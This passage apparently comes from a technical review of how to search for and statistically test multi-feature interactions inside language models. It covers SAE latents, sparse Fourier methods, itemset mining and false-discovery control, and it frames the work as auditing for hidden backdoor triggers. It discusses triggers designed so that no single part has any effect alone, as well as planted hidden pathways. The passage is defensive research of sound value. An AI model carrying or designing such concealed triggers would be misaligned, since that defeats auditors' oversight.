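| 224 | 1.10% | 2.57 | 0.43% |
| 256 | 0.92% | 2.15 | 0.43% |

The last column barely changes, so the approximation fits these data well. It implies that more than half of the reported pairwise residual is fitting error, even with 256 coalitions.

The steering experiment used 512 combinations for fitting, which gives a factor of 1.37. Dividing 0.389 by this factor leaves about 0.28 for higher-order interactions. This rough estimate suggests that pairwise interactions are not enough to predict combined steering.

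Results for individual subjects also show the fitting error. When Ma and colleagues added pair terms, the residual on unseen combinations rose in five of the 14 subjects. For law questions, it rose from 0.77 to 0.93. The true residual cannot rise, because a pairwise model can set the pair coefficients to zero.

This experiment measured accuracy, which changes only when a different answer gets the highest score. *How to use and interpret activation patching* warns that such measures overstate changes at thresholds and miss large changes elsewhere. Some of the apparent interaction could therefore come from using accuracy as the measure, even if the directions' effects on the logits are additive.

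Ma and colleagues also compared pairs with triples by replacing the 120 pair terms with 120 terms chosen at random from the 560 possible triples, 50 times per prompt. The pairwise model ranked coalitions better than the typical triple model in all 18 main settings.

This shows that pairs are more useful than random triples, but not that three-way interactions are absent. Suppose the latents have many weak pairwise interactions and one strong three-way interaction. A random selection of 120 of the 560 triples includes that one only 21% of the time, so most controls miss it. Every control is also at a disadvantage because it lacks the pair terms.

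A fairer test would add triples to the pairwise model. Adding every triple gives 697 coefficients, too many to determine from 384 coalitions, but a researcher with one candidate triple needs to add only one coefficient. Alternatively, the researcher can measure all eight combinations of the three features on many prompts, keeping the other features in place, and average the three-way differences. The confidence interval should then come from resampling whole prompts, as Ma and colleagues do for their estimates.

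### The size and background of an intervention

The effect measured by removing one feature at a time already includes some interaction with other features. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) studies activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state with its value on another prompt, and shows that a component's measured effect depends on whether the rest of the model is processing the original prompt or the altered one. The difference between the two effects is an interaction contrast computed from four runs.

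In GPT-2 small, for example, one attention head helps complete sentences with the right person's name. Restoring this head alone in the altered run improved the score by 2.58, but replacing it in the original run worsened the score by only 0.29, giving an interaction of −2.28. An auditor who only replaced the head in the original run would have concluded that it had little effect.

Groups of components can also interact strongly. Replacing the 26 heads of the known circuit for this task lowered the score by 4.75, while replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other heads helped the model when the circuit was intact but pushed it towards the wrong name when the circuit was disabled. These components are attention heads rather than features, but the same four-run contrast applies to latents.

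Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the interaction between a component and the rest of the model. The bound depends on how far each of them moves and how sharply the later computation curves, so small changes should look more additive. Consistent with this, when Ma and colleagues subtracted only half of each latent's contribution instead of all of it, the first-order residual fell in eight of nine settings. A reported interaction is therefore specific to the size of the change, and a small change can miss an interaction that complete removal would reveal.

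### Why the two kinds of test can disagree

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that a network's responses to the activation vectors produced by ordinary text generally do not determine the effect of an intervention. Two networks can give identical outputs for all of these vectors but respond differently along a direction in which the vectors never vary. Every correlation, probe and significance test on ordinary text then gives the same result for both networks, yet moving the activation vector along that direction can raise the output in one and lower it in the other.

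The proof concerns the effects of single interventions, but a similar argument applies to interactions. Suppose features B and D always appear together in natural text. One network computes ReLU(A + B − 1), and a second computes ReLU(A + D − 1). The two networks give identical outputs on natural text, and A and B have an interaction contrast of 1 in both, so a researcher could not tell them apart using any amount of such text. When A is present, however, removing B and leaving D in place changes the first network's output from 1 to 0, while the second's stays at 1.

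How much this matters in practice depends on how widely natural activations vary. Guo and colleagues used groups of at most 11 prompts, whose activations can vary in at most ten directions, so nearly all of a typical steering change lay outside those directions. A larger sample would cover more directions.

Their experiments still show a large gap between gradients and linear probes in predicting whether removing a single latent raises or lowers the output. Across four language models, predictions from the network's gradient (the slope of its output with respect to the activations) had the right sign 91–97% of the time, compared with only 17–35% for predictions from a linear probe.

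The probe's score is below 50% partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe read only the final token, and many latents were active only on earlier ones. In three of the models, the probe predicted almost no change for about 30–37% of the latents, although the gradient predicted a clear one. These near-zero predictions explain less of the result for Llama-3.1-8B, where the figure was 4%, but that model had only 23 selected cases.

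A gradient-based estimate of the joint effect of two changes adds their separate effects, so its interaction contrast is always zero. Gradients can help a researcher choose which latents to test, but detecting an interaction requires joint interventions or second derivatives, which measure how the output's slope with respect to one feature changes as another feature changes.

### Activations the model never meets

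Interventions have the reverse problem, because they can test the network on activation vectors that no text produces. Suppose every prompt contains feature A, feature B or both, and a unit computes ReLU(1 − A − B), so it is never active on natural text. If a researcher removes both features, the unit's activation becomes 1, and the interaction contrast is 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. This interaction is a real property of the network, but it never affects the network's behaviour in use.

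Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that interventions often produce activations that depart from the network's natural ones. For instance, if natural vectors fill a disc, combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of another can produce a point outside the disc. In language models, they found departures after adding average differences between groups, swapping learned directions, and replacing activations with SAE reconstructions. A departure is harmless if it does not affect later layers, but it can mislead the researcher if it activates a pathway that the network does not normally use.

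Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can recognize the misleading cases. They added hidden pathways designed to stay inactive on every test prompt to four language models, then ran about 1.4 million interventions. Some interventions produced the expected answer only through a hidden pathway. Distance from natural activations poorly predicted which interventions did this. On a pronoun task, the usual distance measures did worse than chance because interventions that used a hidden pathway were often closer to natural activations than those that did not.

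A better check forced later neurons back into their natural ranges and measured how much of the effect disappeared. This worked well when a pathway pushed individual neurons outside those ranges, but much less well when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural. Limiting each neuron separately cannot rule out unnatural combinations, which are a particular concern when testing for interactions.

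The danger may be modest in ordinary use. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons being outside their natural ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one task, but only for directions that Liu and Chen had optimized while excluding the model's main directions for that task. They tested swaps and the addition of directions, not the removal of many latents at once, so we cannot tell from these figures how often Ma and colleagues' coalitions produce misleading results.

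A researcher can check some coalitions against ordinary text. In the chemistry example, the researcher can remove the "teacher" feature from the activations on prompts that contain both features, then compare the target's response with its response to chemistry prompts whose users never claimed to be teachers. If the responses match, the intervention is probably a fair substitute for natural text for that coalition. If they differ, the altered activations may be unnatural, or the two groups of prompts may differ in some other way. Matching the prompts closely, so that only the claim to be a teacher changes, helps separate these explanations.

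## Searching among the possible combinations

Removing "teacher" from a chemistry prompt tests a combination that someone already suspects. An auditor who does not know which combination matters has to find candidates first. A dictionary of 32,768 latents contains about 537 million pairs, 5.9 trillion triples and 48 quadrillion sets of four.

Computing time and data limit the search separately. If a researcher artificially activates each set of latents in a separate run and measures the output, at 1,000 runs per second, testing all pairs takes six days and testing all triples takes 186 years. Counting how often latents activate together on ordinary text takes less computing time. At four bytes per count, a table of all pairs fits in about 2 gigabytes and a table of all triples in about 23 terabytes.

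Faster computers don't help if the text never contains the combination. If three independent latents are each active on one token in a thousand, all three are active on one token in a billion. Collecting 20 examples would take about 20 billion tokens, twice as many as Tigges and colleagues searched for strong neuron activations. With 100 latents active on every token, a sample of 10 million tokens contains at most 1.6 trillion triples, so at least 72% of the possible triples never occur.

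Practical methods therefore examine only a small share of the candidates, and each relies on some assumption about which ones it can skip.

### Pruning rare sets

Frequent-itemset mining began as a way to find products that shoppers buy together. It relies on the fact that a set of features cannot have more support than any of its subsets, because every example that contains the whole set also contains each part. The best-known algorithm, Apriori, works upwards from single features:

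1. Choose a minimum support, such as 50 examples, and discard every feature below it.
2. Count the pairs of remaining features and discard those below the minimum.
3. Count a triple only if all three of its pairs survived, then continue to larger sets in the same way.

If A and B occur together 120 times, A and C 70 times, and B and C 30 times, the algorithm never counts the triple, which can occur at most 30 times.

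This pruning never loses a set that meets the minimum, whatever kind of interaction the set has. How much work it saves depends on the data. If 1% of pairs meet the minimum and are scattered at random, only about 6 million triples remain to be counted. But if the latents are independent and each is active on 0.3% of tokens, a typical pair occurs about 90 times in 10 million tokens, so a minimum of 50 removes almost no pairs, even though a typical triple is expected to occur less than once.

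Repeated text causes the opposite problem. If a boilerplate sentence appears 50 times and activates the same 100 latents each time, all 2¹⁰⁰ subsets of those latents reach the minimum support. Mining algorithms avoid this by reporting only closed sets, to which no latent can be added without reducing the support. Tarone's method uses similar pruning to skip sets that are too rare to reach statistical significance.

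A frequent set shows only that its latents occur together. Mining is more useful if the researcher chooses a target, such as a neuron firing or the model refusing, and counts only the examples in which it occurs. If the target is a perfect conjunction of latents, each of them must be active in all of those examples, so a single pass over the 32,768 latents finds them. If 60 latents are active in at least 90% of the examples, they form 34,220 triples, which is few enough to test individually.

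This shortcut has some familiar weaknesses. Some of the 60 latents will be nearly always active, and some will be more general versions of others, such as "animal" for "dog". Absorption can also make a latent inactive on the examples where its feature matters. If the target responds to either of two conjunctions, the parts of each may be active in only half of the examples.

### Growing sets from strong parts

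A greedy search scores all pairs, keeps the strongest, and tries adding one more feature to each. If it keeps 1,000 pairs from 32,768 latents, it examines about 33 million triples instead of 5.9 trillion. The search finds a triple only if at least one of its pairs scores well enough to be kept.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, measured how often this condition holds for interactions among a model's inputs. They listed the feature sets with the largest Fourier coefficients of the model's response, then scored each set by the fraction of its subsets with one feature fewer that were also on the list. Suppose the list contains the empty set, A, B and the pair AC. AC scores one half because A is on the list but C is not. The other three sets score 1, so the average is 7/8. For 20 examples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, the average was always above 80%.

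An ordinary conjunction automatically has this structure, which makes the result less surprising. If each feature is present half the time, the AND of three features has eight Fourier coefficients, one for every subset, each of size 1/8. A greedy search should therefore find conjunctions in experiments that mask half of the features.

On natural text, the result depends on how the search scores its candidates. Suppose three independent features are each present in 1% of examples, and a target is active when all three are. The correlation between one feature and the target is only about 0.01, so a search that ranks features by correlation or variance explained could easily drop it. But the feature is present in 100% of examples where the target is active, compared with 1% overall. A search that ranks features by the ratio of these two rates would put it near the top.

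A greedy search fails on parity, whatever score it uses, when each feature is present half the time. Single features and pairs are then uninformative, so the search has no basis for choosing which features to combine. Butler and colleagues confirmed the problem with an artificial function made of ten parities, each involving five features. Gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones, fitted this function poorly. On a function that also included all the smaller subsets of those features, the boosted trees did much better than other models.

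### Reading candidates from weights

Another way to shorten the list is to examine a trained network's weights. Tsang and colleagues proved that features can interact in a feedforward network only if their paths meet at a hidden unit. Their method, Neural Interaction Detection, searches the first hidden layer for such units.

The researcher first trains a small network to predict the outcome from the features, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero. The strength of a candidate set at one hidden unit is then

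strength = (influence of the unit on the output) × (smallest absolute weight from the set to the unit)

A unit's influence is the sum, over all later paths, of the product of the absolute weights along each path. Suppose a unit has an influence of 2 and weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 for features A, B and C. The pair AB then has a strength of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, and the triple ABC has a strength of 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. At each unit, the algorithm considers only the two features with the largest weights, then the top three, and so on. It sums each set's strength over all units, ranks the sets, and adds them to an additive model one at a time until predictions stop improving. With 32,768 features and 500 units, there are at most about 16 million candidate sets of all sizes.

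On ten artificial functions with ten variables each, the pairwise version of the method achieved an average AUC of 0.92. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen true interaction ranks above a randomly chosen false one. Additive Groves, the tree-based method by Sorokina and colleagues, achieved 0.87 and took far longer to run. In a test with 1,000 variables and 950 true pairs, the pairwise version achieved an AUC of 0.984.

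Even with that AUC, an average of about 8,000 of the roughly 499,000 false pairs ranked above a true pair. With the same AUC and 537 million pairs, the average would be about 8.6 million. The top of the list may still be accurate, but a high AUC does not guarantee it.

The higher-order version also tends to merge overlapping pairs. Tsang and colleagues report that it often detects a single three-way interaction in x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃, which contains only pairwise interactions. Correlated features can produce false interactions or hide real ones.

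Random masking removes those correlations. Tsang, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Interaction Interpretability*, masked random parts of an input 5,000 times and recorded another model's outputs. They trained a small network on the results and applied Neural Interaction Detection to it. For a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, they repeated this on 1,000 records with about 40 features each and counted which interactions recurred. The search took less than an hour and used only the click model's inputs and outputs.

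Both papers looked for interactions among inputs. To apply the idea inside a language model, a researcher could multiply each neuron's input weights by the latents' directions to get a weight from every latent to every neuron. This would work best if each neuron takes input from few latents. If each neuron responds equally to many pairs, as in the construction by Hänni and colleagues, the greedy algorithm would list only one of those pairs for each neuron, and the choice would be arbitrary.

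### Sparse Fourier search

*SPEX* finds large Fourier coefficients without listing every possible set of features. Kang and colleagues treat each word or sentence of a prompt as a feature, mask different subsets, and record a score such as the model's logit for "positive". They assume that only a few coefficients are large and that each of these involves only a few features.

Suppose for now that only one coefficient matters, the one for the set of words 3, 7 and 12. This coefficient multiplies a parity function, so changing whether word 7 is masked reverses the sign of its contribution, while changing word 8 has no effect on it. A researcher could identify the set by changing one word at a time, but a text of 1,000 words would require 1,000 changes. *SPEX* instead changes many words at once, in 55 patterns taken from an error-correcting code. The resulting signs encode the set. The decoder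 can recover the set if the number of words in it plus the number of wrong signs is at most five, so a three-word set allows two wrong signs.

A real response has many coefficients, so *SPEX* divides them into 256 groups. It picks 256 masks, and a Fourier transform of their responses gives the sum of the coefficients in each group. If a group has only one large coefficient, the decoder can identify it. The algorithm makes three such groupings at random and subtracts each coefficient it finds from all three, which may leave another large coefficient alone in its group. For about 1,000 to 2,000 features, this takes 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 runs, because each grouping needs the unchanged set of 256 masks plus another set for each of the 55 patterns.

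Kang and colleagues then predicted the model's response to 10,000 new random masks for each text. This table gives the share of variance explained (R²), averaged over texts. A dash means fitting all pairs was impractical.

| Task and length | *SPEX* | Best model of separate effects | Model with all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Sentiment, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | – |
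| Questions over articles, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Questions over articles, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | – |
| Numerical questions, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 | – |

*SPEX* is about as accurate as the pairwise model on texts short enough for that model to fit all pairs. Its main advantage is that it also works on much longer texts, although it leaves 29–45% of the variance unexplained on the longest ones.

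*ProxySPEX* needs about a tenth as many model runs as *SPEX* to produce equally accurate explanations. Butler and colleagues mask random subsets of the features, fit gradient-boosted trees to the model's responses, and calculate the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly. They keep only the largest coefficients, and about 200 were enough in their tests. The method needs fewer runs because it assumes that when an interaction has a large coefficient, some of its subsets do too. A lone parity doesn't fit this assumption because it has only one nonzero coefficient, so it is easier to find with *SPEX*.

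Neither method suits conjunctions of many features. The AND of ten features has 1,024 coefficients, each of size 1/1,024, and some involve more than five features, the limit that Kang and colleagues chose for *SPEX*. Converting the coefficients to dividends would leave a single term, but the search would first have to recover the many small coefficients.

Butler and colleagues also applied *ProxySPEX* to internal components. They treated the 96 attention heads in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as features and ablated random subsets of them 5,000 times, which took about two and a half hours. For each ablation, they measured the model's accuracy on 120 history questions. When they used the fitted interactions to choose which heads to remove, the model did better on 111 other questions than when they used the heads' separate effects alone. Interactions within a layer accounted for more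 of the variation in the last three layers than in the first three.

Part of that within-layer interaction comes from the ablation method. After removing some heads, Butler and colleagues scaled up the remaining heads in the same layer to compensate. With 16 of 32 heads remaining, they multiplied each by 2, and with 15 remaining, by 2.13. The effect of any head therefore depends on how many others in its layer are present, even if the model only adds their outputs. They scaled every layer in the same way, so the scaling alone does not explain the increase with depth.

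### Formulas that describe a neuron

Compositional explanations start from a known target and search for a logical formula that matches it. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of an image classifier. They used images whose pixels people had labelled with 1,105 concepts, such as "water", "blue" or "bathroom". For each unit, they marked the 0.5% of pixel locations with the highest activations and looked for the formula with the highest intersection over union (IoU). IoU is the number of locations where the unit and the formula are both active, divided by the number where at least one is.

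There are about 12 billion ways to chain three of these concepts with AND, OR and AND NOT, so Mu and Andreas used beam search. They kept the ten best single concepts, combined each with every other concept, kept the ten best results, and repeated. One unit best matched "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Allowing formulas of up to ten concepts raised the mean IoU from 0.059 to 0.099.

Few of these formulas describe conjunctions. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units and judged that 88 had a meaningful formula. Ten of those formulas narrowed a concept, in the form "this AND NOT that". The other 78 mostly grouped alternatives, such as different kinds of sports field.

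Conjunctions may be rare in that layer, but beam search is also likely to miss them. Suppose a unit is active at exactly the 100 locations where A and B are both present, and each concept covers 10,000 locations. The formula "A AND B" has an IoU of 1, but A and B alone each have an IoU of 0.01. If ten other concepts have even slightly higher IoUs, the search drops both A and B in the first round, before it can combine them.

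La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, measured how often such failures occur. For each partial formula, their algorithm calculates an upper limit on the IoU that any extension could reach. If this limit is below a score that another formula is sure to achieve, the algorithm discards the partial formula and its extensions. With 1,198 overlapping concepts, it estimated limits for about 100 million formulas per unit but calculated exact scores for an average of 47. It took roughly an hour and a half per unit, about the same as a simple beam search. An earlier speed-up, in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023), is guaranteed to find only the best formula within the beam.

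Beam search returned a different formula from the optimal one for 9%, 23% and 39% of units in three image networks. The differences often involved AND and AND NOT, as the example above suggests. But the optimal formulas fit only slightly better. Among the affected units in one network, they raised the mean IoU from 0.073 to 0.077. Poor search therefore explains little of the poor fit, which is more likely due to missing concepts, the activation cutoff, or units that no short formula describes.

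The optimal search also exposed formulas that could not be tested on the data, another instance of the empty-cell problem. Beam search described one unit as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", but no image showed a ball pit in a dining room. The optimal algorithm applied the exception only to flowers, which did appear in dining rooms.

These explanations describe when a unit is active, and the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that Mu and Andreas did not check whether the explanations reflect the model's computation. However, they used the explanations to build inputs that changed the model's predictions, which provides some causal evidence. The method also needs labelled data, and *CoSy* (2024) points out that the image version mainly suits convolutional networks, where a neuron's activations can be matched to locations in the image.

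### Are interactions few?

Most of these searches work best if only a few interactions matter. Statisticians who design experiments have a rule of thumb, called the sparsity-of-effects principle, that separate effects and low-order interactions usually account for most of a response. The potassium channel described earlier is a partial exception because it has a large four-way term.

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has tried to prove that sparsity follows from more basic conditions. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, show that a network has relatively few large Harsanyi dividends among its input variables if three conditions hold:

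- No interaction involves more than a certain number of variables.
- On average, the network's confidence rises as more of the input is visible.
- Confidence does not fall too sharply when part of the input is masked.

The first condition removes most of the possible sets. With 100 variables and a limit of three per interaction, there are 166,750 possible interactions instead of about 10³⁰. In support of this condition, Ren and colleagues found that high-order dividends were usually close to zero in three language models. They also plotted dividends by size for image, tabular and point-cloud networks, and found that a few were large and most were near zero.

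The other two conditions are natural for image recognition, where masking a dog's face removes evidence of a dog, but less natural for behaviours an auditor cares about. In the laboratory example, where a mention of explosives cancels the effect of claiming to be a teacher, the average response is 0.67 with one feature, 3.33 with two and 2 with all three. The average falls at the last step because the third feature makes the model more likely to withhold instructions.

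A trigger with ten parts breaks the third condition, because its average response is only 0.1% of its full value when each part is masked half the time. Yet it is as sparse as possible, with only one non-zero dividend. The theorem's conditions are therefore sufficient for interactions to be few, but not necessary.

Sparsity also depends on the mathematical description. An AND has few dividends but many Fourier coefficients, and parity has the opposite pattern. The number of "large" interactions depends on the cutoff, which Ren and colleagues set at 5% of the largest interaction. Many interactions just below the cutoff could add up to a substantial effect.

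The evidence from *SPEX* needs similar care. For reviews of more than 1,000 words, it used about 82 coefficients on average, which Kang and colleagues report as roughly 10⁻³⁰² of all possible interactions. That share is tiny mainly because there are so many possible sets. An algorithm with three groupings of 256 can recover only a limited number of coefficients in any case, and the 82 it found left 29% of the variance unexplained.

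Better evidence comes from fits that include every term up to some order. In Ma and colleagues' main experiments, for example, separate effects explained most of the variation. But these results, like those on inputs, describe one prompt at a time. A model could use a few dozen interactions on each prompt but billions in total if they differ between prompts.

### The worst case

Without such assumptions, the search can be hard, as in the learning theory problem of sparse parity with noise. Each example is a list of n random bits, and its label is the parity of k of those bits, flipped with some probability. The task is to find which k bits determine the parity. A greedy search fails here too, and trying every set of k bits takes time proportional to nᵏ. In 2012 Gregory Valiant found a faster method, but its running time of about n^(0.8k) still grows rapidly with k.

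Valiant also reduced the search for a single correlated pair among n otherwise random variables from about n² steps to n^1.62. For 32,768 latents, ignoring constant factors, that is about 21 million steps instead of a billion. The saving matters little for a dictionary of this size, because researchers can already count every pair.

Noisy parity takes a lot of computing time to find, but around a hundred examples contain enough information to identify a three-way parity among 32,768 features, even with 10% of the labels reversed. By contrast, given a target, a rare conjunction is easy to recognize from a handful of examples, but collecting those examples may take billions of tokens.

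Neither difficulty necessarily applies to a trained network that researchers can experiment on. If they can change one feature at a time, they can find the k bits of a parity in about n runs, plus repeats to average out noise, because only those k bits change the output. *SPEX* makes this faster by testing many features at once. Researchers can also read the network's weights, which are not available in the learning problem.

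Training may also favour interactions that are easier to find. Butler and colleagues cite theoretical work in which networks learn high-order terms by building on lower-order ones. A network that learned this way would contain the lower-order interactions that a greedy search needs. This helps less if someone plants a trigger deliberately, because they can design it so that none of its parts has any effect alone.

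### From inputs to internal features

Few of these methods have been tried on internal features. The table shows what the papers tested.

| Method | What it combined | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Interaction Detection and its 2020 extension | Model inputs | Outcome or model output |
| *SPEX* | Words, sentences or image patches | Model output |
| *ProxySPEX* | Inputs, training images or 96 attention heads | Model output |
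| Compositional explanations | Concepts that people labelled in the input | Internal neuron |
| Dividends in the work by Ren and colleagues | Model inputs | Model output |

None of these searches combined SAE latents. Ma and colleagues fitted every pair among a few selected latents, so they did not need a search. Clarke formed clusters from pairwise co-occurrence and did not mine larger sets.

The number of latents is not the main obstacle, because a typical SAE has only about 100 active latents on any one token, and removing an inactive one changes nothing. Those 100 latents form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. With the settings that Butler and colleagues used for inputs, *ProxySPEX* would need about 1,300 to 5,300 runs for 100 features, which would take a few seconds at 1,000 runs per second. *ProxySPEX* has already handled 50,000 "features", although these were training images and the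 analysis relied on 300,000 retrained image classifiers from earlier work.

An auditor with a suspicious prompt could therefore search its active latents thoroughly, though the earlier warnings about absorption and unnatural activations still apply. But removing latents can reveal only combinations that the prompt already contains. If a backdoor needs three rare features and no prompt in the test set has all three, the auditor has to find or write one that does, or activate the latents artificially, which again means searching among 5.9 trillion triples.

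## Controlling false discoveries

A search over 5.9 trillion triples of latents will find coincidences as well as any real interactions. Researchers usually guard against coincidence with a p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no real effect. But if no triple were connected to the target, a researcher who reported every triple with p below 0.05 would still report about 290 billion of them.

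Ranking patterns by frequency does not prevent false discoveries. *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* (Hämäläinen and Webb, 2017) describes a search of a benchmark dataset for frequent rules of the form "examples with A usually have B". In each of the 197 million top-ranked rules, A and B occurred together less often than expected by chance.

### Correcting for the number of tests

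The strictest approach limits the family-wise error rate, the probability of reporting at least one false interaction. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. For a 5% error rate and all triples, the threshold is

0.05 / (5.9 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁵

The correction works because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, regardless of how the tests depend on one another.

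A more lenient approach limits the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false interactions among those reported. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, with a target rate q and m tests, has three steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most k × q/m.
3. Report the first k results.

If 1,000 triples pass at q = 0.05, the threshold is 8.5 × 10⁻¹², which is 1,000 times Bonferroni's. Hämäläinen and Webb prefer to control the family-wise error rate when a false discovery would be intolerable, or when few of the tested patterns are likely to be real. They consider the FDR better suited to exploration. An auditor can accept some false candidates when collecting them for further tests, but probably not when about to report a backdoor.

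Candidate sets overlap, so their p-values are not independent. The Bonferroni correction is still valid, but it can be needlessly strict. If 100 triples are active on exactly the same tokens, it corrects for 100 tests when there is effectively only one. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee requires independent tests or certain kinds of positive dependence, which would be hard to verify for millions of overlapping sets. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version allows any dependence, but it divides the threshold by 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/m, which is about 30 for all triples.

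Overlap also makes a low FDR less reassuring. Suppose A and B jointly activate the target. Hundreds of triples that add an unrelated latent to A and B will also be associated with the target, and they count as true discoveries. If a list has 900 such triples and 100 false ones unrelated to A and B, only 10% of the list is false. But merging the 900 triples into a single finding leaves one real finding and 100 false ones.

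Hämäläinen and Webb illustrate how an irrelevant feature can be included in an associated set with the example of being male, having prostate cancer, and having a name that contains a "G". All three occur together more often than they would if sex were independent of the other two, although the name is irrelevant. One remedy is to split the set in two in every possible way and require a positive association between the two parts each time. This set fails when the "G" is separated from the other two properties. The remedy excludes irrelevant features but does not test for an interaction, because two features with purely additive effects on a target would also pass.

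### Sets that are too rare to test

In 1990 R. E. Tarone pointed out that a multiple-testing correction does not have to count every test. Suppose a target is active in half of all examples and a triple occurs in only three. Even if the target is active in all three, the p-value is ½³ = 0.125. No result could make this triple significant at 0.05, so it can never be a false discovery.

Fisher's exact test is the usual test for a two-by-two table of counts. If a set occurs in x of N examples and the target is active in n of the N, the smallest p-value the test can give is

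smallest p = C(n, x) / C(N, x)

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x examples from n. The formula applies when x is at most n and the target is active in no more than half of the examples. In a large dataset with balanced classes, the smallest p-value is about ½ˣ. This gives the minimum number of examples in which a set must occur to have any chance of passing a Bonferroni threshold:

| Sets tested | Threshold | Minimum examples |
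|---|---|---|
| One, chosen in advance | 0.05 | 5 |
| 1,000, chosen using other data | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 15 |
| All pairs of 32,768 latents | 9.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 34 |
| All triples | 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 47 |
| All sets of four | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 60 |

The minimum number of examples per set rises slowly with the number of tests because each extra example halves the smallest attainable p-value. There are about 11,000 times as many triples as pairs, but testing them all requires only 13 more examples per set. Finding those examples is harder, and can take tens of billions of tokens if the latents are rare. A rare target reduces the number of examples needed. If the target is active on 1% of tokens, the smallest attainable p-value with x examples is about 0.01ˣ, and eight examples can be enough.

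Tarone's idea leads to a circular problem, since the threshold depends on how many sets are testable, and whether a set is testable depends on the threshold. Terada and colleagues solved this in 2013 with an algorithm called LAMP, which Llinares, Sugiyama and Borgwardt (2014), in *Identifying Higher-order Combinations of Binary Features*, describe and speed up. It works as follows:

1. Choose a high minimum support, and use itemset mining to count the sets of any size that reach it.
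2. Divide 0.05 by the smallest p-value that a set with exactly this support could have. The result is the largest number of tests for which such a set could still be significant.
3. If the count is within this limit, lower the minimum support by one and repeat. If the count exceeds the limit, go back one step and stop.
4. Test only the sets that reach the final minimum, with a threshold of 0.05 divided by their number.

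The table below shows the end of such a search on imaginary data with balanced classes.

| Minimum support | Sets that reach it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 500,000 | 1,677,722 |
| 24 | 600,000 | 838,861 |
| 23 | 700,000 | 419,430 |

The algorithm stops at 24 and tests 600,000 sets with a threshold of 8.3 × 10⁻⁸. This is about ten million times the threshold for all triples, even though the search covers sets of every size. The family-wise error rate stays below 5% because the algorithm chooses the sets only by how often they occur, without using whether the target is active in the same examples.

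Llinares and colleagues start from a low minimum support instead and stop each count as soon as it exceeds the limit. Their method was at least ten times faster than the original in 17 of 18 test cases. One of their datasets had 20,242 examples and 44,504 features, more than many SAE dictionaries have, and the final minimum support was 41. With balanced classes, this would mean more than 50 billion sets occurred in at least 40 examples. They warn that with so many testable sets, LAMP is barely better than a plain Bonferroni correction. SAE latents could easily cause the same problem, because repeated text makes many of their combinations frequent.

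LAMP tests whether the target is associated with the presence of the whole set, and a set can pass this test even if its features don't interact. Suppose a target is active in 50% of all examples and in 80% of those with A, while B is irrelevant. Among 1,000 examples with both features, the target is active in about 800 instead of the expected 500. This excess is about 19 standard errors, so LAMP reports the pair, although its interaction contrast is zero. Every set that LAMP finds therefore needs one of the interaction tests described earlier.

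A set of latents and a target can also appear related only because both are common in one kind of text, such as computer code. Llinares-López, Papaxanthos and colleagues (2015), in *Searching for significant patterns in stratified data*, extend Tarone's idea to a test that compares examples only within groups and then combines the results. They designed it for groups of patients, but a researcher could group examples by document type instead.

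### Shuffled labels and graded activations

Permutation testing can account directly for the overlap between sets. In the Westfall–Young method, a researcher shuffles the target's labels among the examples, tests every set, and records the smallest p-value. After 1,000 shuffles, the 50th smallest of these p-values is the threshold for a 5% family-wise error rate. Shuffling the labels leaves the latents unchanged, so 100 triples that are active on the same tokens still behave like one test.

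Repeating a full search for every shuffle would be very slow. In *Fast and Memory-Efficient Significant Pattern Mining via Permutation Testing*, Llinares López, Sugiyama and colleagues (2015) mine the data once and update all the shuffles together. They also don't compute most of the records exactly, because only the smallest 5% affect the threshold. They recommend 1,000 to 10,000 shuffles. By contrast, estimating a p-value of 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ for a single triple would take more than 100 trillion shuffles.

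Shuffling labels tests for association, as LAMP does. To test for interactions, a researcher can combine this idea with the earlier method of randomly reversing the signs of all residuals in a document together. In each round, the researcher applies the same signs to all candidate sets and records the largest ratio of interaction contrast to standard error. The threshold is the 95th percentile of these recorded values.

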